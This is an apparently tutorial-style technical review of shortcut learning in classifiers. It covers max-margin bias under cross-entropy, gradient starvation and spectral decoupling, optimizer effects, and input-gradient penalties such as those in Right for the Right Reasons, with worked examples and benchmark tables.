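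Once every answer is right, scaling up the weights lowers the loss without changing the rule, which depends only on the weights' direction. If the weights grow tenfold, two examples with signed scores of 1 and 2 now have scores of 10 and 20. Their losses become about $e^{-10}$ and $e^{-20}$, so the first is roughly 22,000 times the second. Nearly all the remaining gradient therefore comes from the examples with the lowest signed scores, and the weights turn in the direction that raises those scores.

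An example's margin is its signed score divided by the length of $w$. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, if a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on cross-entropy turns $w$ towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The shortest $w$ that gives every example a signed score of at least 1 points in this direction, and its smallest margin is $1/\lVert w \rVert$.

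### A hundred examples worked by hand

The training set has 100 examples, and each input has three parts. The first is the stable feature, which equals the label, either +1 or −1. The second is the shortcut, which has size 4. Its sign matches the label on 90 examples and is opposite on the other 10, which are counterexamples. The third is noise of length 10, at right angles to both features and to every other example's noise. The noise doesn't help classify new examples, but the classifier can use it to memorize the training examples.

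Let $a$ be the weight on the stable feature, $b$ the weight on the shortcut and $c_i$ the weight on example $i$'s noise, with its sign chosen so that a positive $c_i$ helps that example. The signed scores are

$$a + 4b + 10c_i \;\text{ (shortcut right)}, \qquad a - 4b + 10c_i \;\text{ (shortcut wrong)},$$

and the task is to make $a^2 + b^2 + \sum_i c_i^2$ as small as possible while keeping every score at 1 or more.

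A rough calculation shows why training favors the shortcut. Using only the stable feature requires $a = 1$, so the sum of squared coefficients is 1. Using only the shortcut requires $b = 0.25$, which contributes 0.0625 to the sum but leaves the ten counterexamples at −1. Raising each of them to +1 through its own noise takes $c_i = 0.2$, which adds 0.04 per counterexample, or 0.4 altogether. The total is 0.4625, less than half the sum for the stable feature.

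For the exact answer, suppose every signed score equals 1. Each $c_i$ then makes up whatever the two features leave missing, and the cost becomes

$$a^2 + b^2 + 0.9\,(1 - a - 4b)^2 + 0.1\,(1 - a + 4b)^2.$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$2a + 3.2b = 1, \qquad 3.2a + 17b = 3.2,$$

with the solution $a = 0.2845$ and $b = 0.1347$. The noise weights are 0.018 for each of the 90 examples and 0.125 for each counterexample. They are all positive, which confirms that no example's score should exceed 1. The squared length is 0.2845, and the margin is 1.87.

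A new example has noise in a direction that training never touched, so only the two features contribute to its score. It scores $0.2845 + 0.5387 = +0.82$ if the shortcut agrees with its label, and $0.2845 - 0.5387 = -0.25$ if it doesn't. The same calculation with some of the weights fixed at zero gives the alternatives:

| Parts of the input used | Stable weight | Shortcut weight | Margin | New example, shortcut right | New example, shortcut wrong |
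|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature only | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Stable feature and noise | 0.50 | 0 | 1.41 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Shortcut and noise | 0 | 0.19 | 1.59 | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Everything | 0.28 | 0.13 | 1.87 | +0.82 | −0.25 |

The largest-margin classifier gets all 100 training examples right. It scores 90% on new data from the same source and 10% on a shifted test where the shortcut is right only 10% of the time. It has memorized the training counterexamples, since the two features together contribute −0.25 to each one's signed score and the noise contributes +1.25. The stable feature has a larger weight than the shortcut, but the shortcut feature is four times as large, so on new data the shortcut determines the prediction whenever the two disagree.

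This outcome depends on the size of the shortcut and the amount of data. If the shortcut were smaller than about 1.5, the model would classify new counterexamples correctly. More data has the same effect, even if the proportion of counterexamples stays the same. With 200 examples, 20 of them counterexamples, a new counterexample scores −0.01, and with 210 it scores +0.01. This is because each additional counterexample requires more memorization, whereas the same increase in the stable weight works for any number of examples. The description-length account of Marty and colleagues has the same structure.

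### The general argument

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made this argument for random noise in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. When the stable feature determines the label, the shortcut adds no information, so the usual explanation of shortcut learning, that the shortcut improves prediction on the training distribution, can't be right in that case.

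In their task, every input has $d$ dimensions. One holds the stable feature, one holds the shortcut, and the rest hold Gaussian noise. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so the noise acts much like the private directions above. If the classifier adds up the counterexamples' noise vectors and uses the sum as weights, each counterexample's signed score rises in proportion to $d$, while the other examples' scores change by random amounts that grow only like $\sqrt{d}$. With enough dimensions, the classifier can therefore memorize the counterexamples with little effect on the other examples' scores.

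Puli and colleagues proved that if counterexamples make up less than a tenth of the data, and both $d$ and the shortcut are large enough, then with high probability the largest-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. The classifier's accuracy on new counterexamples is then at or below chance. The proof shows that the effect exists but is of little use for predicting when it begins, because its constants require more than five million dimensions for each counterexample.

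The effect also appears in experiments at far smaller sizes. Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 dimensions and a shortcut of size 10 that was right 90% of the time. Training accuracy reached 100% and the loss fell to about $10^{-9}$, so optimization had not stalled. On a test set where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, accuracy was below 40%. The classifier had fewer weights than examples, so the effect does not require more parameters than examples. In a run with 200 dimensions, the classifier still put some weight on the shortcut but got every test example right.

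Penalizing large weights, the standard remedy for overfitting, did not solve the problem. In an 800-dimensional version of the task, the best penalty raised accuracy on the reversed test to only about 50%, and stronger penalties lowered it. The calculation above suggests that this is because a large feature needs less weight than a small one to produce the same output, and so incurs a smaller penalty. A gradient penalty on the shortcut would reduce its weight directly, but this requires knowing which input to penalize.

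### Gradient starvation

*Gradient starvation* describes what happens during training, before the network reaches the end point covered by the largest-margin argument. Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term for cases in which the most frequent features in a dataset prevent a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. In their simplified network, the time needed to reach a given confidence is inversely proportional to how common a class is and to the size of its inputs.

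In the worked example, all the weights start at zero and every example pushes with strength 0.5. The total push is 50 on the stable weight and $0.5 \times 4 \times (90 - 10) = 160$ on the shortcut weight. Since the shortcut is also four times as large, its contribution to the scores grows 12.8 times as fast. By the time the 90 examples that fit the shortcut reach a signed score of 2, each pushes with strength 0.12, and their combined push on the stable weight has dropped from 45 to 11. The classifier now learns little from them, although it has barely used their stable feature. In transformers trained on parity tasks, examples that a shortcut already handles saturate in the same way.

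In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formalized the idea by describing a wide network with its tangent kernel and splitting its behaviour into independent features, each with a strength. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. They proved that this happens under cross-entropy when two features have different strengths and are slightly mixed in the examples. Squared error leaves the kernel's patterns independent, but cross-entropy links them because each example's contribution to the gradient depends nonlinearly on its total score.

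The same dependence appears in the hundred examples. The largest-margin classifier's weight on the stable feature is 0.50 without a shortcut, 0.40 with a shortcut of size 1, and 0.28 with a shortcut of size 4.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the crescents were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not bring back the curved boundary.

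### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces the usual penalty on the weights with a penalty on the squared output:

$$\sum_i \Big[\log\big(1 + e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2} f(x_i)^2\Big].$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an example's loss is lowest at a signed score of about 3.4 and rises beyond it, so a strong feature can no longer lower the loss by growing without limit. In the kernel analysis, the term that linked the features cancels out.

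Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty, called spectral decoupling, on coloured MNIST digits, again labelled low or high. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched 80% of the labels in one part of the training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set. Test accuracy was 23.7% with default training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0%.

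The penalized network still used colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the reversed colour, both networks were right 9.4% of the time. But the default network gave these answers with complete confidence and the penalized one did not, so in the penalized network shape could outweigh colour when both were present. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using the test set, as was customary for this benchmark, so the score measures what the method can do with the right setting, but one would still need a way to find that setting.

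In the CelebA task, networks must recognize blond hair, and gender is the shortcut. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. With default training, networks classified 94.6% of test images correctly overall but only 40.4% in the worst group. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy by three points. Pezeshki and colleagues got this result with a variant that pulls the outputs towards a target value instead of zero, with a separate target and strength for each class.

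Spectral decoupling gave mixed results on medical images. Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, trained networks to find prostate cancer in tissue slides. On slides from another hospital, spectral decoupling improved accuracy by 9.5 percentage points. The researchers then added a shortcut by cutting small squares out of 25% of the benign images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. On a test with the pattern reversed, the simple penalty made no difference. The variant with per-class targets raised accuracy from 75.2% to 83.7%, but only after extensive tuning on the test set, and small changes to the settings removed much of the gain.

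Pohjonen and colleagues also trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They added a large set of negative images, all from one Spanish hospital, so an image's source predicted its label well. AUC on outside data fell by 0.065 to 0.067, with or without spectral decoupling. They conclude that spectral decoupling makes networks more robust to changes such as blur and staining but did not stop them from using this shortcut.

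### When equal margins remove a shortcut

Puli and colleagues attribute the success of spectral decoupling to its effect on the classifier's outputs. A classifier that uses only a perfect stable feature gives every example the same margin, whereas one that relies on a shortcut tends to give larger margins to the examples that fit it. A loss that favours equal margins should therefore favour the stable feature. Pezeshki's explanation instead assumes that training examples are nearly at right angles to one another, but the method also works in the linear task, where this is far from true.

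They call such losses *margin control*. In each one, the loss falls as the signed score rises to some target, then increases again. Spectral decoupling is one of them. Another adds the gentler penalty $\lambda \log(1 + f(x)^2)$. A third, $\sigma$-stitch, treats a score that exceeds the target by some amount as though it fell short by the same amount. The fourth, $\sigma$-damp, computes cross-entropy on the signed score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the score grows:

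$$\ell_{\sigma\text{-damp}}(m) = \log\big(1 + e^{-m\,(1 - \sigma(m/T))}\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

This loss is lowest at a signed score of about $1.28\,T$. On the linear task, default training stayed below 50% on the reversed test, while training with the margin-control losses reached 100% or close to it within 5,000 passes through the data.

In the worked example, however, the margins are already equal. All 100 training examples have a signed score of exactly 1, and the classifier still follows the shortcut. Whatever values $a$ and $b$ take, the private noise can bring every example to the same score, so equal margins do not determine which rule the classifier learns. If training starts from zero weights, spectral decoupling leads to the shortest weight vector that gives every example the target score. This vector points in the same direction as the largest-margin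 solution, so the classifier makes the same mistakes.

Puli and colleagues' guarantee for the linear task therefore needs conditions that the example breaks:

- The stable feature must determine the label and have the same size in every example.
- At least one training example must contradict the shortcut.
- The noise must be random, and the input must have fewer dimensions than there are examples.

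Under these conditions, requiring equal margins gives more equations than weights. A solution that uses only the stable feature satisfies all of them, and random noise almost surely rules out any other. The worked example has more weights (102) than equations (100). If its noise were random and confined to 60 shared directions, there would be only 62 weights, and equalizing the margins would remove the shortcut.

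Large networks have many more weights than examples, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Puli and colleagues nevertheless tested the losses on a pretrained image classifier and a pretrained language model. Besides CelebA and Waterbirds, they used CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic comments and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. They compared two existing methods that first train an ordinary network and use it to guess which examples contradict the shortcut. Just Train Twice gives those examples more weight in a second training run, and Correct-n-Contrast trains a second network to represent examples with the same label alike. The table gives accuracy on the worst group when nobody labels the groups, even for choosing settings:

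| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 67.8% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 74.2% | 77.9% | 66.8% |
| $\sigma$-stitch | 76.7% | 74.5% | 66.0% |
| $\sigma$-damp | 70.8% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

All four margin-control losses beat default training on all three datasets, though each figure averages only two runs. Equal margins may not be the reason. In each dataset, one class makes up more than three quarters of the examples, and Puli and colleagues gave the two classes different targets or strengths. Blond men belong to the rarer class, so a setting that favours that class could improve results for them even if the network relied on gender as much as before.

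The size of spectral decoupling's gain also depends on how default training is tuned. When Puli and colleagues used group labels to choose the learning rate and weight decay, default training scored 72.8% on CelebA's worst group, compared with the 40.4% that Pezeshki and colleagues reported. Spectral decoupling scored 81.4% under the same conditions, so its lead shrank from 43 points to 9. Puli and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate and strong weight decay help because they also keep margins from growing.

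### Changing the optimizer

The optimizer also affects which feature the network relies on. *Muon*, which engineers have recently adopted for language models including DeepSeek-V4, changes how a gradient becomes a weight update. The gradient for a layer is a matrix, and a singular value decomposition splits it into separate directions, each with a strength. Ordinary gradient descent moves the layer furthest along the strongest directions. Muon sets all the strengths to approximately 1, so the layer moves about the same distance along each direction.

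Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare the two on a two-layer linear network, which they can solve exactly under squared error. The correct mapping from input to output consists of components with strengths $s_k$. Under gradient descent from small weights, the learned strength $\sigma_k$ of each component follows

$$\frac{d\sigma_k}{dt} = 2\sigma_k\,(s_k - \sigma_k).$$

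Under gradient descent, the network's estimate of a component with strength $s_k$ stays near zero, then rises quickly and levels off after a time proportional to $1/s_k$, so the network learns strong components first. Under a simplified version of Muon, all components grow at the same rate, and each stops after a time proportional to $\sqrt{s_k}$. If one component is four times as strong as another, gradient descent learns the stronger one in about a quarter of the time it needs for the weaker one, while simplified Muon takes twice as long.

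The worked example cannot show this difference because its weights form a single row. The gradient therefore has only one direction, and the simplified update just rescales it. Showing the difference requires a network with several hidden units.

Dragutinović and colleagues used cross-entropy to train small convolutional networks, one with SGD and one with Muon, on MNIST digits. They added one bright pixel to each image whose position indicated the digit, so the handwriting and the pixel each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated a different digit. The SGD network relied on the handwriting for longer, and when the two features disagreed, its final answers followed the handwriting more often than the pixel. The Muon network started using the pixel earlier and ended up following it more often. A simple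 classifier could still recover both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so the networks differed in how much weight they gave each one.

The result depended on the pixel's brightness. When the pixel was faint, the handwriting was the stronger component, and SGD learned it first, which protected the network from the shortcut. As the pixel became brighter, SGD learned the pixel first, and Muon did better on images without the pixel. The same change occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel. These comparisons use each network's best score during training, and finding that score requires images on which the shortcut fails.

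Earlier studies, including *The Rich and the Simple*, suggested that Adam resists shortcuts better than SGD because it is less biased towards simple rules. But in the pixel task, Adam did worse than SGD when the pixel was faint. An optimizer that learns all features at once reduces the dominant feature's advantage, which helps only if the dominant feature is the shortcut.

Dragutinović and colleagues found a related problem in a small transformer that continued number sequences moving around a circle of eight numbers by a fixed step. They trained it on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and tested it on −2. With SGD and squared error, it handled the new step nearly as well as the step of 2. With Muon, it learned the training steps but failed on the new one. SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers switched to cross-entropy or added standard transformer components.

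## Two colour rules and a gradient penalty that switches between them

Weight decay did not remove the shortcut in the linear task, but penalizing only the shortcut might remove it, if someone can specify where the shortcut is. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested this in *Right for the Right Reasons*, using images that a network can classify perfectly by either of two rules, which depend on different pixels.

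### Two rules in 25 pixels

Each image is 5 by 5 pixels, and each pixel has one of four colours. Each pixel is represented by its red, green and blue values, so the input has 75 numbers. In class 1, the four corner pixels all have the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither condition holds, so a network can get every label right by checking the corners, the top row, or some mixture of the two.

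Ross and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units. With cross-entropy and slight weight decay, it learned the corner rule consistently across random restarts. They identified the rule from the input gradients, which were largest at the corners. LIME, which alters parts of an input and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, highlighted the same pixels.

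To explain the preference for the corner rule, Ross and colleagues note that the four corners can match in only 4 ways, while the three top pixels can all differ in 24. A more specific reason may be that, although the full rules are equally predictive, a network that has learned only part of the corner rule does much better than one that has learned only part of the other. Suppose that the colours are otherwise random and the two classes are equally common. Two corner pixels always match in class 1 and match 24% of the time in class 2, so comparing them is enough to classify 88% of images correctly. Two of the top pixels never match in class 1 and match 40% of the time in class 2, so comparing them classifies only 70% correctly.

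### The objective

To change the rule, Ross and colleagues minimized

$$\underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{gradient penalty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}.$$

In the first term, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the network's predicted probability for that class. In the second term, the mask $A$ has an entry for each input number of each example. The designers set $A_{nd}$ to 1 where input $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and the term penalizes the squared input gradient there. Where $A_{nd}$ is 0, this term does not limit the network's sensitivity to the input. The third term is ordinary weight decay.

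The penalty uses log-probabilities, which Ross and colleagues found worked best. With two classes and a score $f$, we can see why. The two log-probabilities add up to $\log\sigma(f) + \log(1-\sigma(f))$, where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and the derivative of this sum is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k\log\hat y_k = -\tanh\!\left(\frac{f}{2}\right)\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}.$$

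For a confident network, the factor in front is close to 1 in magnitude, so the penalty is roughly the squared gradient of the score. The gradient of the probability would instead have the factor $\sigma(f)(1-\sigma(f))$, which is 0.25 at a score of 0 and 0.00005 at a score of 10. A network could avoid a penalty on that gradient by becoming more confident, which cross-entropy already encourages.

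The log-probability version has the opposite loophole. The penalty is zero at $f=0$, so a network that gives both classes 50% on every image incurs no penalty. When Ross and colleagues made $\lambda_1$ too large, their networks performed no better than guessing.

Accuracy on ordinary held-out data can't guide the choice of $\lambda_1$. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising it until the first two terms are about equally large, and report that being off by a factor of ten makes little difference. In most of their experiments, this meant $\lambda_1 = 1000$, with $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$.

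### Why training needs second derivatives

The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so differentiating it with respect to a weight, as gradient descent must, gives a mixed second derivative. For a score with input gradient $g_d = \partial f/\partial x_d$ and a weight $\theta$,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\, g_d^2 = 2\,g_d\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_d}.$$

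For a single hidden unit, $f = v\max(0, ux)$, the input gradient is $uv$ while the unit is active. The penalty is then $u^2v^2$, and its derivative with respect to $v$ is $2u^2v$. In a larger network, software computes the input gradient with one backward pass, then runs a second backward pass through that whole computation. This avoids building the full matrix of second derivatives, so a training step takes only a few times as much computation as usual.

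Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun introduced this procedure in 1992 as *double backpropagation* and derived the formulas for networks with one hidden layer. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) gives a general description.

A gradient penalty can guide the training of a ReLU network even though the network consists of linear pieces. Training depends on the mixed derivative, taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights. *NeuS2* (2022), a paper on reconstructing surfaces from photographs, proves that this derivative is generally nonzero, although the second derivative with respect to the input is zero. In the one-unit example, the slope $uv$ stays the same as $x$ moves a little, but it changes with $u$ and $v$. The slope also jumps when a unit switches on or off, which makes the penalized loss discontinuous. Etmann argues that these jumps aren't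 a big problem in practice.

### From the corners to the top row

Ross and colleagues set $A$ to 1 at the corners and retrained the network, which then depended on the top row. In each of 1,000 test images, they examined the input gradients that were at least 0.67 times as large as the image's maximum. Nearly all of these were at the corners or in the middle of the top row, and the share in the top row grew as the penalty became stronger or covered more training images. Over a wide range of settings, the network combined the two rules.

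The switch required masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset. When every batch included the annotated images, 50 were enough. The difference probably comes from how often the penalty acts. A random batch of 256 images contains about 13 annotated images if 1,000 are annotated, but fewer than one on average if only 50 are.

The top-row rule also seems to need more data than the corner rule. Without a penalty, the network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy, but with a penalty on everything except the corners, it needed fewer than 100. A penalty on the corners alone, which pushes the network towards the top-row rule, lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Whether the network can learn the top-row rule therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the objective.

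These results are based on input gradients, the same quantity that the penalty reduces. A shifted test set of images that meet exactly one of the two conditions would provide stronger evidence.

### Finding the second rule without being told the first

Someone who doesn't know the shortcut can't write the mask by hand. Ross and colleagues therefore let each trained network supply the mask for the next. They train a network with no mask, mark the inputs with the largest gradients on each training example, and train a new network with a penalty on those inputs. They then add the new network's largest gradients to the mask and repeat:

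$$A_{t+1} = A_t \cup M_c\big[\nabla_x f_{\theta_t}\big].$$

Here $M_c$ marks every input whose gradient is at least $c$ times the largest gradient for that example. With $c = 0.67$, it usually marked 2% to 5% of the inputs.

On the colour images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy gradients and low accuracy, as one would expect if only two rules fit the data. The low accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because Ross and colleagues had to raise $\lambda_1$ from a thousand to a million for the third network, and they caution that such a strong penalty may make the accuracy figure misleading. They give more weight to the gradients, which stopped changing in a meaningful way.

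The procedure also exposed a shortcut in a small tabular dataset. Ross and colleagues joined 4 measurements of iris flowers to 30 measurements of breast tumours, so that either part could predict the label. A network trained by default averaged 92% accuracy on ordinary test data and 81% without the flower measurements. With repeated masking, later networks had smaller gradients on the flower measurements and did better on the test without them. Nobody had marked those four columns as suspect, though a person would still have to choose among the networks.

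### How strong the penalty must be in the linear example

In the linear task with a hundred examples, we can calculate the penalty needed to change the rule. The score is a weighted sum, so its input gradient on the shortcut is the shortcut's weight $b$, and this is the same for every input. Adding $\lambda b^2$ to the squared length that the largest-margin classifier minimizes gives

$$a^2 + (1+\lambda)\,b^2 + 0.9\,(1-a-4b)^2 + 0.1\,(1-a+4b)^2,$$

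where $a$ is the weight on the stable feature and the last two terms are the cost of memorizing through the noise. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$2a + 3.2b = 1, \qquad 3.2a + (17+\lambda)\,b = 3.2,$$

and therefore

$$b = \frac{1.6}{11.88+\lambda}, \qquad a = 0.5 - 1.6b.$$

A new counterexample has a score of $a - 4b = 0.5 - 5.6b$. This is positive when $b$ is below 0.0893, which requires $\lambda > 6.04$. The calculation holds for every $\lambda$ because the noise weights stay positive.

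| Penalty $\lambda$ | Stable weight | Shortcut weight | Margin | New example, shortcut right | New example, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.285 | 0.135 | 1.87 | +0.82 | −0.25 |
| 6.04 | 0.357 | 0.089 | 1.80 | +0.71 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.383 | 0.073 | 1.74 | +0.68 | +0.09 |
| 100 | 0.477 | 0.014 | 1.48 | +0.53 | +0.42 |
| Infinite | 0.500 | 0 | 1.41 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

At the threshold, the margin is only 4% smaller than without the penalty. The two rules were nearly equal in cross-entropy, so a modest penalty is enough to change which one the network learns.

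In a classifier trained with cross-entropy and very weak weight decay, $\lambda$ corresponds to the strength of the gradient penalty divided by that of the weight decay. There is a threshold because weight decay favours the shortcut and the gradient penalty opposes it. Without weight decay, even a tiny penalty on $b^2$ would eventually drive the shortcut's weight to zero, because the other weights could keep growing and push the cross-entropy towards zero by themselves. This might take a very long time.

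### Penalizing pixels or deleting them

Engineers who know which inputs carry the shortcut could also set those inputs to zero in every training example. In the linear task, this gives the same result as an infinitely strong penalty, shown in the last row of the table. But the weights on a zeroed input receive no gradient, so they stay at their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. Engineers therefore have to zero the input at test time too.

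Deletion makes a rule based only on those inputs impossible, whereas a penalty adds to the training loss when the network uses them. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe such penalties in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* as a way to approximate a constraint that keeps the network's reliance on some concept below a set tolerance. They point out that a penalty of finite strength need not enforce the constraint exactly. In the formula for $b$, for example, the shortcut's weight shrinks as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches zero.

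In a nonlinear network, the penalty has a more serious gap, because it acts only on the slope at the training points. Suppose the shortcut always has the value −4 or +4, and a network computes

$$h(x) = \max(0, x+1) - \max(0, x-1) - 1.$$

This function is −1 for every $x$ below −1 and +1 for every $x$ above 1. It follows the shortcut completely but incurs no penalty, because its slope is zero at both −4 and +4. A network could avoid the penalty the same way on the colour images, since each pixel has only four possible values with gaps between them. Gradient descent apparently didn't find such a function, which could have kept the third network accurate. But the extreme penalty on that network makes this hard to judge. The default network depends smoothly on the corners, but a penalized network may not.

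Randomizing the shortcut closes this gap. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso and Kersting (2019) add copies of a training example that keep its label but change the irrelevant feature. They show that, in a linear largest-margin classifier, adding these copies approximates constraining the feature's weight to zero. In the worked example, we could copy all 100 examples with the shortcut's sign reversed. Any weight on the shortcut would then raise the score of either the original or its copy and lower the other by the same amount. Both must score at least 1, so the best value of $b$ is exactly zero. The function $h$ would fail too, because it gives an example and its copy opposite answers. However, someone must know how to change the feature sensibly, and Ross and colleagues preferred gradients partly because they don't require this.

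They also had a reason to prefer a penalty to deletion, since people make mistakes when they mark irrelevant inputs. If a marked pixel is useful, a network can still use it despite the penalty, but not if the pixel has been deleted. Both methods fail if the mask is too small. In the hospital X-rays, most regions of the image were enough to identify the source, so masking one region by either method would have left the shortcut available elsewhere. Later tests on realistic images had to address this kind of problem.

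Engineers can apply the same choice inside the network. Fel and colleagues penalize the output's dependence on a direction in the network's internal activity, so a bird classifier can still represent the background as long as its answer doesn't depend on it. They found that projecting the direction out, the internal counterpart of deletion, can leave traces that a quadratic classifier detects.

### When the rules share pixels

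The colour task is convenient because its two rules use separate pixels. Suppose the second rule instead used the first three pixels of the top row, one of which is a corner. Deleting the corners would remove the shortcut, but it would also leave only two of the second rule's three pixels, and comparing two pixels classifies only 70% of images correctly. A moderate penalty on the corners could still favour the second rule, which would use one penalized pixel while the corner rule uses four, but a very strong penalty would suppress both rules.

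Repeated masking also fails when rules overlap, and networks can create overlap even when the rules are separate. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, gives a case with two inputs that are both positive in one class and negative in the other, so either is sufficient. The first network learns a diagonal boundary that uses both, presumably because neither is easier to extract. Its gradients are large on both inputs, so the mask covers both and the next network has no unpenalized input to use. Ross compares such a uniform penalty to ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) applied to the network's local linear approximation. The penalty favours small gradients without favouring either rule. The 2017 paper had concluded that when accuracy falls, the procedure has covered all the possible models, but in the 2018 thesis Ross says only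 that it may have.

The remedy in the thesis is to train several networks together and penalize them for having similar input gradients:

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda\sum_{i<j}\cos^2\!\big(\nabla_x f_i,\, \nabla_x f_j\big).$$

The cosine between two gradients is zero when they are at right angles. When two networks were trained this way on the diagonal example, one learned a horizontal boundary and the other a vertical boundary.

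Penalising the overlap between two networks' input gradients can separate rules that use exactly the same inputs. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, trained networks on points $(x, y)$ where $2xy$ and $x^2 - y^2$ have the same sign, which is also the label. Both rules need both coordinates, so a penalty on either coordinate affects both. If the points are spread evenly, deleting $x$ limits any classifier to 75% accuracy. But the rules' gradients, $(2y, 2x)$ and $(2x, -2y)$, have a dot product of $4xy - 4xy = 0$ everywhere. Two networks trained together with the overlap penalty recovered the two rules fairly well, while a network trained in the usual way learned a combination of them.

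On images, networks can satisfy this objective without learning different rules. Some pixels never change, such as those at the edge of a handwritten digit, and a network can have an enormous gradient on them without affecting any prediction. Those gradients dominate the cosine, so it barely reflects the pixels that affect predictions. Two networks can also split the image by using alternate pixels, which makes their gradients perpendicular even though both networks respond to the same object. The researchers therefore suggest compressing each image into a few numbers that describe how the images vary, then applying the penalty to those numbers.

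## How well gradient penalties remove image artefacts

Ross and colleagues also tried the gradient penalty on handwritten digits, where a shifted test could show whether the network's rule had changed.

### A grey square that gives away the digit

Ross and colleagues built *Decoy-MNIST* by adding a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each MNIST image. In the training images, the square's shade is $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so a zero has a white square and a nine has a dark grey one. In the test images, the shade is random. The small network from the colour task reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% on the test with ordinary MNIST, but 99.6% and only 55% with Decoy-MNIST. A network that used only the square would have scored about 10% on the test, so this one combined the square with the digit's shape. Ross and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the decoy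 rule isn't very simple, and it does require telling ten shades apart.

Penalizing the input gradient on the square in every training image returned test accuracy to the level of ordinary MNIST. Repeated masking, which takes each mask from the previous networks' gradients, also recovered this accuracy after one round, without anyone marking the squares. In the last round, though, some networks used the squares again.

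Later papers use the name "Decoy-MNIST" for different datasets, so scores are comparable only within a paper. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts squares in all four corners, which lowers accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) fills half of each image with a decoy and swaps the two halves at random. Default training scores 15.1%, and a gradient penalty raises this to 72.5%. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) returns to a small corner square, and the corresponding scores are 63.9% and 92.2%.

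### Coloured patches on skin photographs

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, studied a naturally occurring shortcut in 21,654 photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). The dataset contains 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant examples. About half of the benign photographs show a colourful patch, but none of the malignant ones do. Every lesion photographed with a patch is therefore benign, and the odds of malignancy are about twice as high in photographs without a patch as in the whole dataset.

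Instead of drawing thousands of masks by hand, Rieger and colleagues used a program that divided each photograph into regions of similar colour and marked those that differed strongly from a typical light skin tone. They then retrained the last layers of VGG16, a pretrained image classifier, and compared the gradient penalty with their own method, *contextual decomposition explanation penalization* (CDEP), which needs no second derivatives. CDEP follows the patch's pixels forward through the network, separates the patch's contribution to each output from the rest, and penalizes that contribution.

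| Training | AUC, images without patches | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Default, patched images left out of training | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

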